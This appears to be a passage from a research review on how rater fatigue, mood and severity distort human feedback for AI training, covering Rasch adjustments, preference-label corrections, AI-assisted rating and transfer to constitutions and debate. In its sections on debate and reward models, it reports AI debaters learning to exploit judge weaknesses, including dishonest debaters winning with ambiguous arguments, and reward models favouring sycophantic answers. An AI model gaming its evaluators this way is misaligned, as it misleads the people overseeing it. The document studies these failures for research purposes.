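Each response has a quality, each rater has a severity, and each criterion, such as coherence or factual accuracy, has a difficulty, meaning how hard it is to score well on. The threshold is how reluctant a rater is to move up to score k specifically. Suppose that quality minus difficulty minus the threshold for a 6 is 1. A rater of average severity (0) is then e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely to give a 6 as a 5, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either. Because each rater has their own thresholds, the model can also identify raters who overuse the middle of the scale.

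The model estimates each rater's severity from answers that more than one rater has scored. If two raters score the same answers and one consistently gives lower scores, that rater is stricter. If they have no answers in common and no other raters link them, a low average could mean a strict rater or a weak set of answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend several ratings for each answer, for example from three to five people, with enough overlap to connect all the raters.

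They tested the method on 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI project on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four seven-point scales. Most sources were AI models, and the others included human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article. Where at least two people had scored the same summary, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because raters often gave a 7, which leaves little variation to agree about. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

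In the raw averages, the best AI model was T5, which was trained on the news articles' own summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that one of the two had been rated by severe raters, including one who was harsh and also tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

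The researchers call their work a proof of concept, but the new ranking needs more caution than that label suggests. They fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate one model for all 19. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, so a source that drew strict raters can still look worse or better than it is, depending on how each fit sets its scale. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of every article they saw. A strict rater would therefore have lowered every source's average, and severity alone should have done little to change the order of the sources.

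Treating a rater's severity as error is a choice. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 safety ratings of AI conversations and found detection rates of 39.1% for Asian moderators and 28.7% for White ones. If the stricter group noticed harm that others overlooked, correcting for its severity would remove that information from the ratings.

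Developers can also adjust a reward model's scores for each rater. Raj's *PEBS* fits a separate line for each person to convert the reward model's score into the rating that person would give, with an offset for severity and a slope for how widely they spread their ratings. Someone with few ratings may look strict by chance, so the method pulls each line towards the average rater's line. Suppose offsets typically differ by 10 points between raters and a single rating typically varies by 20. A rater whose ratings average 10 points too low would get a correction of 5.6 points after five ratings and 9.3 points after 50. On PRISM, a dataset of AI responses scored out of 100, Raj's method reduced the error in predicting people's held-out ratings by 8.58%, compared with a baseline that used one slope for everyone. But this improvement may partly come from predicting the effects of fatigue, because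 a rater who was tired throughout would also have been tired when giving the held-out ratings.

### Adding a term for time

Both methods give each rater one fixed severity, which makes it a rater trait. To capture rater state, the developer can let it change:

severity now = usual severity + c × hours worked

Here c is the severity that each hour adds. If c is 0.1, the average rater from the example above reaches a severity of 0.8 after eight hours, and the odds of a 6 over a 5 fall from 2.7 to 1.2. Models of this general kind already exist in educational testing. NCME's teaching module *DM27 Slides (Rater Models, Version 1.0)* covers extensions that add covariates (background variables such as hours worked), follow scores over time and deal with rater drift.

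Hours are only a stand-in for fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest others that a developer could calculate from ordinary records, including session length, the gaps between judgements and the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. They warn that such stand-ins cannot establish the mechanism on their own, but any of these could replace hours in the formula.

To estimate c, the developer also needs to shuffle the items across the shift, or place the same anchor items early and late. If raters always begin with easy items and end with hard ones, the harder items could cause the scores to fall.

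### What cancels in a comparison

All this helps when raters give scores. It does nothing for preference labels, because severity cancels when one person compares two responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let a response's score depend on the rater's state. One way to spell that out is:

score in a given state = quality + general shift + w × feature

The general shift is the same for every response, like the half point that tiredness took off every score earlier. The feature is some property of the response, such as length or warmth, and w is the extra weight that the state gives it. When a rater compares A with B, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores:

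quality of A − quality of B + w × (feature of A − feature of B)

The general shift cancels out, so the rater's state matters only through w, and only when the two responses differ in the feature. Suppose response A is better by 0.3 but 100 words longer, and tired raters take off 0.5 for every extra 100 words. Rested raters prefer A in 57% of comparisons. For tired raters the difference is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so they prefer A in 45%. If the responses were the same length, tired raters would also prefer A in 57%.

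A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison only if the same person judges both responses in the same state. Some developers build preference pairs from separate ratings, so differences in severity remain. If a strict rater gives a 5 to an answer that deserves a 6, and a lenient one gives a 6 to an answer that deserves a 5, the resulting label favours the worse answer. A Rasch adjustment before pairing is worth the effort for such data.

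### When the labels cannot show the shift

If every label comes from tired raters and they prefer A in 45% of comparisons, the result is the same as if rested raters thought B was better by 0.2. The tired raters' dislike of length becomes part of each answer's apparent quality, and more labels collected under the same conditions cannot separate the two.

A dataset labelled by raters who were all in nearly the same state could look unusually good. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formulation, such data fit the standard picture of one stable preference. The labels would show no drift over the day and no conflict between shifts.

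A developer can measure how the two states differ by sending the same pairs to some raters in the morning and others in the evening, at random. The two rates of 57% and 45% then give differences of 0.3 and −0.2, and the gap of 0.5 between them is the extra weight on length. The developer still has to decide that the morning is the reference.

Anchor items can work even if everyone always labels in the evening. The developer could use pairs that careful experts consider equally good, with one answer 100 words longer. Raters with no length bias would pick the longer answer half the time, and the tired raters in the example would pick it 38% of the time. The experts' own fatigue and mood then matter, because their judgments set the standard.

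Either approach needs many judgements when the change is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 38% between two work shifts, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about 270 independent judgements per work shift. For a change of three points, as in the earlier example of strained raters, the developer needs about 4,400. Judgements from people who share a room and a manager are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

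### Trusting some labels less

Horter and colleagues take a different approach and adjust the rationality parameter β for each label. An AI judge reads the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, then estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The formula turns D into a value of β between 0 and 1:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a label with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Horter and colleagues used steeper settings. On their larger dataset, with k = 30 and θ = 0.4, β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so labels outside that range get a β close to 1 or 0.

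Their smaller dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. The larger one has about 29,000 test cases covering 29. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer that a biased person would give. Besides the three-to-one ratio of biased to correct labels described earlier, they tried other ratios. Mistral-7B, a small open model that answered 42.4% of the larger set correctly before this training, gave these results after it:

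| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random values, did no better than β = 1. The adjusted model also lost almost nothing on a general test of truthfulness. On the smaller dataset, it got 49.2% right, against 9–10% for the fixed versions, but the test had only 21 questions.

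The gains depended on whether the AI judge could recognise the bias. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model outperformed the uncorrected one by more than 80 percentage points. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. When the judge tended to favour the wrong answer for a type of bias, Horter and colleagues reversed its scores, using 20 annotated examples per type.

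No comparable correction exists for fatigue. The gambler's fallacy is visible in the answer a rater picks, which can be checked against a correct answer, but a tired rater's choice of a shorter answer looks like anyone else's. Setting β by the time of day instead might not work either. In an experiment on the smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues set β by how likely the situation was to cause bias, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with no correction. Both answers to a question share the same situation, so the biased and sound labels lost influence together. A β based on the hour would fail in the same way wherever all the labels for a question came from the same hour.

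Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule what a person said they preferred risks being paternalistic. They defend doing so for biases that experiments have long documented. That defence is weaker for fatigue and mood, where the experimental evidence is mixed.

### Where β goes in the formula

Lowering β for a label has a different effect from giving the label less weight. Horter and colleagues put β inside the Bradley–Terry formula, where it multiplies the gap between the two scores. A weight leaves the formula unchanged and multiplies the whole training penalty for a label. A small β and a small weight both make a label pull gently on the scores. But with a small β, the pull barely fades as the gap between the scores grows, so the gap keeps widening if no trusted label pulls the other way.

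In the experiment, trusted labels moved the reward model away from the biased answer. If three biased labels have a β of 0.05 and one correct label has a β of 0.95, a reward model that fits them exactly scores the correct answer 2.5 points higher. Using the β values as weights instead gives the correct answer a lead of 1.8 points. Without either correction, the biased answer leads by 1.1 points.

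Labels from tired raters may show no such opposition. Suppose that all the labels on a pair come from the evening and that the shorter answer wins 62% of the time. This could happen because the shorter answer is one point better and the raters have become less consistent, with β down to 0.5, or because the answers are equally good and the raters lean towards short ones by 0.5. The table shows how far ahead each correction puts the shorter answer.

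| Correction | Fitted lead of the shorter answer | If raters are less consistent (true lead 1) | If raters lean towards short answers (true lead 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Too small by 0.5 | Too large by 0.5 |
| β = 0.5 inside the formula | 1.0 | Correct | Too large by 1.0 |
| Half weight on each label | 0.5 | Too small by 0.5 | Too large by 0.5 |
| Subtract a lean of 0.5 | 0 | Too small by 1.0 | Correct |

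Lowering β, the parameter for rater consistency, exactly corrects a loss of consistency but doubles the error caused by a systematic bias. Subtracting the bias corrects that error exactly but doubles the error caused by a loss of consistency. Because the 62% figure is the same in both cases, the developer needs anchor items to choose between the two corrections.

Giving tired labels half weight changes nothing here because all the labels on the pair are tired and so have the same weight. It helps when there are rested labels too. With equal numbers of each, it moves the fitted lead from 0.74 to 0.82 when the true lead is 1, and from 0.25 to 0.16 when the true lead is 0. The correction is partial, but it reduces the error in both cases, so it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know how tiredness affected the labels.

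Developers can also correct the finished reward model instead of the labels. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It proposes a correction after training that uses few labelled examples to reduce a chosen bias without lowering the quality of the reward. The correction doesn't depend on the cause of the bias, so it would treat a preference for length that came from tired raters like any other. However, the developer has to identify the bias first and decide how much of it is unjustified, since some long answers are better.

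### Changing the work

Developers can also try to prevent rater errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if a rater's state affects the data, then psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure to distressing content matter for data quality as well as ethics. They have not tested whether any of these measures changes the labels.

The right limit would depend on where the strain in preference work comes from. If raters carry it over from safety labelling, the vendor could keep the two jobs separate, or at least avoid giving both to one person on the same day. If it comes from preference prompts about abuse or suicide, the vendor could cap how many of these a person sees in a session. Spreading these prompts across more people reduces each person's exposure but exposes more people.

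There is little evidence that breaks, the obvious remedy for fatigue, improve judgement. In the Swedish study of medical advice calls, nurses rated calls just before a break much as they did just after one. A vendor could test breaks by randomly assigning schedules to raters and comparing how consistently they answer items repeated without their knowledge. Freedom to stop may matter as much as scheduled rest, since the Mechanical Turk workers whose accuracy held steady for months could leave whenever they liked.

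Shuffling the order of tasks costs a vendor almost nothing. In the earlier example, a vendor sent out medical questions in the late afternoon, and the reward model came to prefer a friendly answer to a more accurate one. If the vendor mixes the topics across the day, the raters are just as tired, but their fatigue is no longer concentrated on one subject, so it shrinks the gaps in accuracy and friendliness by similar proportions. The reward model then scores the more accurate answer higher again, by 0.2, compared with 0.3 if the raters were rested.

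Mortágua's master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), goes further and uses annotators' current mood and fatigue to choose who labels each item. It concerns active learning, in which people label only the items a model would learn most from. A recommender program ranks the annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and the top-ranked annotator labels the item.

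The study simulated its annotators, including their moods and fatigue. Each of three groups had 30 annotators with an average accuracy of about 75%. Mood ran from 1 to 10, and each point above or below an annotator's average changed their accuracy by 6%. Fatigue set in after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and rose by one level for every 20 more. Mortágua found no published figure for how much fatigue affects annotation, so she assumed a loss of 2% per level and repeated the tests with 4%.

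The full recommender produced 37% more correct labels than choosing people by past accuracy alone at the 2% setting, and 42% more at the 4% setting. The trained models' accuracy improved much less, by an average of 2.49% and 3.65% across five datasets. On the easiest one, a breast cancer dataset, the model's accuracy started above 95% and the choice of annotator did not affect it.

These gains are weak evidence about real teams, because the recommender used the same fatigue rule that generated the errors. The comparison also favoured the recommender. A system that looks only at past accuracy will tend to overload its best annotators, and one who did all 408 labels in two periods would reach fatigue level 18 and lose 36 percentage points of accuracy at the 2% setting. If 30 annotators shared those labels equally, each would do about 14, well below the 50 at which fatigue begins. Simple rotation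 would therefore have removed fatigue from the simulation without anyone having to measure it, but Mortágua did not test it.

Mortágua suggests measuring mood through self-reports or physiological signals such as pupil size and heart rate. In a real workplace, raters who knew that a low mood meant less work, and so perhaps less pay, would have a reason to report a good mood.

### Confidence and discussion

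Raters can also help correct the data by saying how sure they are. If their confidence is accurate, the best way to combine independent votes on a two-way question is to weight each one by ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the rater's stated chance of being right. Suppose one rater is 90% sure that A is better and two are 60% sure that B is. A simple majority picks B, but the weighted vote picks A, because the weights are 2.2 for A and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for B.

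This method depends on raters' confidence being accurate. In a review of earlier work, Mortágua reports that annotators' confidence is usually reliable, but that unskilled people tend to overrate themselves and experts to underrate themselves. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, group votes weighted by confidence were right only slightly more often than unweighted votes. Fatigue would undermine the method if it lowered raters' accuracy but not their confidence. A rater who still claims 90% confidence but is now right 70% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 when it should be 0.8. A rater who favours warm answers because of strain may also feel entirely sure of them.

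Discussion among raters has a similar weakness. It can bring out a fact that one person missed, but it also makes the raters' votes less independent, which reduces the benefit of averaging. In the same debate experiment, discussion added nothing once people had read the arguments. If a whole shift is tired, talking may only make the raters more confident in a shared mistake.

Discussion may be more useful for setting standards than for judging individual items. In the comments under a post on human oversight, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that carefully selected and trained people could deliberate on a series of questions. An AI system would then draft a constitution from their deliberations for them to criticise. The proposal includes incentives for slow, reflective thinking instead of snap judgements, but it has no results yet.

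A commenter on the post objected to the aim of making people more accurate. He argued that people are inconsistent even in neutral conditions, and that their snap judgements may be an important part of being human. He would rather have AI systems learn an idea of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. Bridgers and colleagues replied that checking whether an AI system had learned this correctly would still need human input. This is a good reply as far as it goes, and it means that a developer who gives up on correcting raters still has to correct the people who do the checking.

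### Help from AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for AI to improve people's ratings. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate, and high-quality raters had labelled the 1,918 sentences in the test set. An AI rater searched the web and gave its verdict 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority vote of crowdworkers.

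People were still more accurate where the AI rater was unsure. On the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold from the values that performed best on the same test set, so this gain may be slightly overstated.

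Routing also cuts the human work by 85%, which should help with fatigue. But the remaining sentences are all difficult, and a day of rating only those might be more tiring per item.

The second method was to show raters some of what the AI rater had found. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions on separate groups of people. Only one clearly improved average accuracy on the difficult sentences, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict. This version raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI rater was right, and they did no worse than people without help when it was wrong.

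Fuller versions made people rely on the AI too much. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they were right significantly less often than unaided raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes the same danger: a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI every time, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it.

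With quotations on screen and a majority vote, people reached 84.5% accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3% overall. By a later round, the unaided accuracy of the same pool of raters had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI rater's full output with its confidence made people less accurate than having no help. A correction that a developer tests once on new raters may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

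The study was not designed to examine tired raters. Jain and colleagues restarted their baseline and ran the studies within each round at the same time because performance can vary with the time of day or week. To allow for differences in speed, they kept only each person's first 28 tasks in most rounds, and the first 42 in one, which would have removed most of any late-session decline. If tired raters defer more to machines, as the research on mental load mentioned earlier suggests, AI help could replace a rater's own lapses with the AI's mistakes, which every rater who sees the same output would share.

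## Whether corrections carry over between methods

Researchers have developed most corrections for rater error on one kind of judgement each, such as exam marks or preference labels. A developer who applies one of them to debate assumes that it still works with different people, material and questions.

### Four meanings of "generalise"

Suppose tired raters choose the shorter of two equally good answers 53% of the time, and the developer corrects the labels by taking 0.12 off the shorter answer's lead in score. This correction could generalise:

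- to new raters, if it also works on people whose labels the developer did not use to estimate it
- to new tasks, if it works on medical questions after the developer estimated it on recipes
- to new judgement formats, if it works when people score one answer at a time
- to new training methods, if it also leaves less of the error in a model trained through debate or a constitution

Changing the training method usually changes the raters, the task and the format too, because debate judges are different people who read different material and answer a different question. Training also uses their answers differently. If a correction fails on a second vendor's raters, there is little reason to expect it to work on debate judges, but it could work on those raters and still fail on the judges. None of the experiments described so far tested a correction for fatigue or mood from one alignment method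 in another, so the evidence below covers changes of rater, task and format.

### New raters and new occasions

Image labelling shows how much individuals can differ. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, with attention checks along the way, and averaged 94.9% accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual workers through their sessions and reports that some workers' accuracy changed considerably. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. This worker passed only six of the ten attention checks. Two others, whose accuracy drifted more gradually, passed theirs, so the checks would have missed their drift.

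These three were chosen because they drifted, so they don't show how common drift is, but they do show why an average can be a poor correction. If one rater in ten loses 30 points of accuracy late in a session and the others lose none, the average loss is three points. Applying a three-point correction to everyone would wrongly discount the labels of the nine unaffected raters and leave most of the tenth rater's error in place.

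A correction may also depend on where the raters live. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that norms about expressing emotion vary between cultures, which could change how raters respond to a very warm answer. Vendors often concentrate their workforce in a few regions, so an estimate from one team may not suit another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest testing this, and their hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

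Even the same raters may need a new correction later. In 2000 Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen analysed the marking of 8,285 schoolchildren's writing by 16 trained raters over seven days. Raters' severity on single days differed significantly from their overall average, and ten of the 16 differed in severity between the first and last days. Congdon and McQueen doubted that one estimate of severity was a sound basis for adjusting the children's scores. Raters may also need different corrections for different tasks. In a 2005 study of a German-language exam, Thomas Eckes found that raters were fairly consistent overall, but much less consistent across speaking tasks and writing criteria than across candidates.

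*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports a similar problem when people rate research ideas. The researchers tuned an AI evaluator to match a first wave of ratings, which cut its error on held-out ideas from 15.35 to 1.86. In a second wave, people gave newly selected AI ideas ratings 0.29 points higher than the first wave's AI ideas had received, which made the tuning appear to have produced better ideas. But they also rated an unchanged human-written idea 0.44 points higher than before. After the researchers subtracted that drift, the estimated change for AI ideas was −0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.77 to 0.45).

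The unchanged idea worked as an anchor item. It was only one idea, so the drift may have been different for others, and nothing links the drift to fatigue or mood. Still, the example suggests that a developer can safely reuse the procedure of rating an anchor again, which would have caught the change, but not an adjustment estimated in the first wave, which would have been wrong by the second.

Switching to an AI judge is a more extreme case of adding a new rater. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI models differed from people in both severity and use of the rating scale, so a severity estimate for a human team does not carry over to the AI judge that replaces it. A developer has to estimate the AI judge's severity separately, as Cong and colleagues did when they fitted one Rasch model to people and another to AI judges.

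### Single scores and comparisons

The most direct evidence on formats comes from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). The study recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge pairs of responses to 720 prompts from Anthropic's preference data. In one format, annotators scored each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which was better, if either, and by how much. The same people judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

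Dsouza and Kovatchev subtracted one response's individual score from the other's to get an implied preference, then compared it with the annotator's stated preference. The two matched in 60% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.50. When they also counted how much better the chosen response was, kappa was 0.54 and the correlation was 0.55, which means that one format accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other.

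Most of the mismatches were mild. About 12% of choices switched from one response to the other, and in another 28% one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, but people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. In the study of answers drawn from people's own ChatGPT histories, raters repeated their choice in only 68% of comparisons after three days. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators did not repeat either format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the 40% mismatch.

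They summarise agreement as weaker across formats than within a format, but this holds only after they remove the items on which annotators disagreed most, which automatically raises agreement between annotators. On the full data, an annotator's own preferences matched across formats with a kappa of 0.50, while two annotators using the same format reached 0.38 for single scores and 0.40 for comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for corrections, since changing the format altered judgements less than changing the annotator did.

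The hard items, however, changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. The ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give roughly 0.11. A developer who uses single scores to choose which items to reserve for rested raters would therefore choose mostly the wrong ones for comparisons. The overlap between people and small AI models was below 0.07.

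The evidence on how quickly raters tire in different formats is much weaker. According to *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, quality fell by 0.08 an hour when people compared two options and by 0.06 an hour when they used a five-point scale. If these figures are right, a correction fitted to comparisons would overcorrect the five-point ratings by a third. But the paper doesn't define "quality" or give margins of error, and its groups of five were too small to rule out chance.

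### Reliability in different formats

A correction that changes the rationality parameter β faces a further difficulty, because people may be much more reliable in one feedback format than in another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this for a person who gives a robot feedback by demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes, or stopping the robot partway. In one simulation they set β at 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. They chose these values for the simulation rather than measuring them in people.

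The values do show why a fixed rule for fatigue might not transfer. Take two options one point apart and let fatigue halve β:

| β when rested | Picks the better option, rested | Picks the better option, β halved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.2% | 1.2 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 10.9 points |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

Halving β produces a loss of 11 points in the middle row and about one point in the others. A developer who instead applied the observed 11-point loss to the easy and very difficult formats would overcorrect both by a wide margin.

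Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people. For each of five goals, each person gave five demonstrations by steering a dot across a coloured grid, and five comparisons by choosing between traced routes. Steering was difficult because the dot moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing, whereas comparisons had no time limit. For each goal, the researchers estimated β from the other four goals and used it to infer what the person was aiming for. This worked better than setting β to 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people got almost entirely right. The estimate therefore carried over to new goals within the same format, but correcting β helped only in the format where people made more mistakes.

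Whether β carries over to new goals also depends on the kind of error. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the best β for people who were too short-sighted was nearly the same whatever the goal. For people who were too optimistic, it varied widely between goals, and using an estimated β was no better than assuming β = 1. A bias caused by fatigue could follow either pattern.

Their advice to guess too low a β if unsure may not suit a developer who is moving to a new format and training a standard reward model. When two options are one point apart, a person picks the worse one 27% of the time at β = 1 and 0.7% of the time at β = 5. If β is set too high, their learning program treats mistakes as so unlikely that it rates the person's real goal as almost impossible, whereas too low a β only leaves it uncertain. Their program can stay uncertain because it assigns a probability to each of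 many possible goals. A standard reward model settles on one score per response, and a low β for some of the labels stretches the gaps between those scores. In the earlier example, a β of 0.5 doubled the error when raters leaned towards short answers.

Horter and colleagues think their correction, which sets β separately for each label, could extend to demonstrations, but they tested it only on pairwise preferences. They also warn that its settings may need to change for another dataset or group of annotators.

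### The argument for transfer

Irving and Askell expected knowledge about people to stay useful as algorithms change. Getting from there to a correction that works in another training method takes four premises:

1. The same rater states arise under the new method.
2. Those states change people's judgement in the same way.
3. The new method uses judgement in a form that the correction can act on.
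4. Training does not steer towards cases where the correction fails.

If all four are true, the correction should remove about as much error as before. If one is false, the correction may do nothing or increase the error. Suppose tired debate judges lean towards the briefer debater by only 0.04, so that debater wins 51% of evenly matched debates. Subtracting the 0.12 estimated from preference labels leaves a lean of −0.08, which is twice as large and in the opposite direction, and the briefer debater now wins 48%.

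### From preference labels to a constitution

In the constitutional method of 2022, people still compared responses for helpfulness, so any correction for preference labels applies to those comparisons unchanged. Such a correction is harder to apply to the people who write the principles.

Authors probably experience different states from raters. A rater may make hundreds of similar choices in a shift, many about distressing prompts. An author works on one document for weeks, can stop when tired, and is more likely to face deadline pressure. A correction based on hours worked since the morning is therefore of little use for authors, although tiredness and low mood can still affect a day's drafting.

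Nobody has studied how fatigue and mood change the way people write principles, so there is no evidence that they affect authors and raters in the same way. A tired rater might pick the shorter answer, while a tired author might keep an old sentence that needs replacing or choose vague wording to end an argument. These are guesses, but neither of the author's mistakes resembles a preference for short answers.

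The clearest obstacle is the form of the judgement, because a developer can subtract 0.12 from a score but not from a written principle. The nearest substitute is to adjust the principle's effects. An AI judge could apply the draft principle, and then a neutral one, to the same 1,000 pairs of equally good answers. If it chose the warmer answer 530 times with the draft and 500 times with the neutral version, the developer could reword the draft or correct the judge's labels. This test measures how much the draft favours warmth but not why, because an author who deliberately wanted more warmth could have written the same sentence.

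Public votes on principles, such as those Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected in 2023, are easier to correct. A developer could adjust for people who reject nearly every rule, or give less weight to votes cast late in a long session. These adjustments would not help with the next step, when a few people merge the popular rules into one text.

The assumption that the model can't steer toward the hours when an author was tired holds best here, because the text stays the same during training. The model can still find answers that the AI judge overrates, but that would happen even if the authors had been well rested.

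### From preference labels to debate

A vendor could employ the same people in the same shifts as raters and as debate judges, so the same fatigue and moods should arise, though perhaps at a different rate. A 600-word debate takes two or three minutes to read, longer than many comparisons, so a judge makes fewer decisions per hour. A correction based on hours worked is therefore more likely to carry over than one based on the number of items completed. Neither correction applies if the judge is an AI model.

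Fatigue and mood are less likely to change judgement in the same way across methods. If tired raters prefer short answers because they are quicker to read, that preference may matter little in debate, where the judge has to read both sides before deciding and the rules may cap the length of each turn. Tired judges may instead favour the more confident side, or whoever spoke last. The debate experiments described earlier show that rhetoric can move verdicts by several points, but none compared rested and tired judges.

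Many corrections for preference labels also suit debate verdicts, because a verdict is a choice between two sides and the Bradley–Terry model can describe it in the same way. If tired judges give the briefer side 53% of the votes in evenly matched debates, the developer can take 0.03 off that side's reward and add it to the other's. Debate requires the correction earlier, though. In preference learning, the developer can discover a bias after collecting all the labels and fit the reward model again. In debate, the model learns from verdicts as training proceeds, so the developer needs the correction before they arrive, or has to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training.

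On a leaf question, the judge answers "yes" or "no" about one claim, so there is no second response to cancel a general tendency towards "no". Adjusting for severity could therefore be useful, although it has no effect on a comparison. The adjustment would require the same people to answer many shared questions, whereas a debate may need only one answer from one person.

The premise about steering is the weakest, because debaters earn rewards for finding whatever still sways the judge. In an invented example, ten features of an argument, such as brevity or a confident tone, each move a tired judge's verdict by three points. If each appears in 10% of debates, the average shift is three points. A correction that covers nine of them reduces it to 0.3 points. If debaters then learn to use the tenth feature in every debate, the shift returns to three points, even though the correction for the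 other nine still works. According to AISI, earlier studies at OpenAI with human participants found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. A correction for length would not address either tactic.

### Verdicts on each correction

The table applies the four premises to the main corrections. Its entries are inferences from the evidence above, and none comes from a direct test of transfer.

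| Correction | Preference learning | Constitution writing | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for severity | Useful only for pairs built from separate scores | Could adjust votes on principles, but not the text | No use for verdicts between two sides; possible for leaf questions |
| Subtract a measured lean | Works if anchor items show the lean | Only through the AI judge's choices, and it may remove something the authors intended | Works at first; needs new anchor items as the debaters change |
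| Lower β, or give doubtful labels less weight | Works if there are trusted labels on similar pairs | Nothing in the text to weight | Possible for verdicts; weak where one leaf answer decides the debate |
| Weight by confidence | Works if tired raters know they are less accurate | Possible for votes | Possible, though the gain in one experiment was small |
| Limit hours and add rest | Plausible if rest restores judgement | Plausible, but little help with deadlines | Plausible, but debaters can still exploit rested judges |
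| Mix topics and stagger shifts | Keeps fatigue from falling on one subject | Authors can return to drafts on different days | Puts rested and tired judges on the same panel |

### The case for changing the work

The lower rows of the table contain fewer obstacles, which supports changes such as rest, rotation and staggered schedules in general. A statistical adjustment has to match the direction, size and form of an error. Rest affects raters before they make a judgement, so it can help without anyone working out how fatigue would have changed that judgement. It might improve a preference label, a draft principle and a verdict even if fatigue affects each of them differently. It also removes some of the errors that debaters could learn to exploit.

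This argument still assumes that the same kind of strain arises under the new method. Breaks suited to a long run of comparisons won't relieve an author who is anxious about a launch date. The argument also assumes that the strain affects judgement under the new method and that the correction relieves the strain. On this last point, the best evidence described earlier is discouraging, because Swedish nurses rated calls in much the same way before and after a break. Their judgement may not have been impaired before the break, though.

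The premise about steering also still applies. In the earlier example, a judge who errs on 2% of ordinary questions could be wrong on 40% of the questions that trained debaters raise. Rest might keep that figure from rising to 58%, but would not lower it to 2%.

Giving raters more time per judgement means collecting fewer judgements, which matters more for methods that already collect few. AISI lists as an open question whether extra time to reflect helps once the smaller quantity of training data is taken into account. Suppose doubling the time per comparison halves both the number of labels and a three-point bias. With 10,000 labels on one kind of response, the typical total error falls from about 3.0 points to 1.7, because most of it came from bias. With only 100 labels, it rises from 5.8 points to 7.2, because most of it came from chance. A pace that suits a large preference dataset could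 therefore be wrong for a small set of verdicts.

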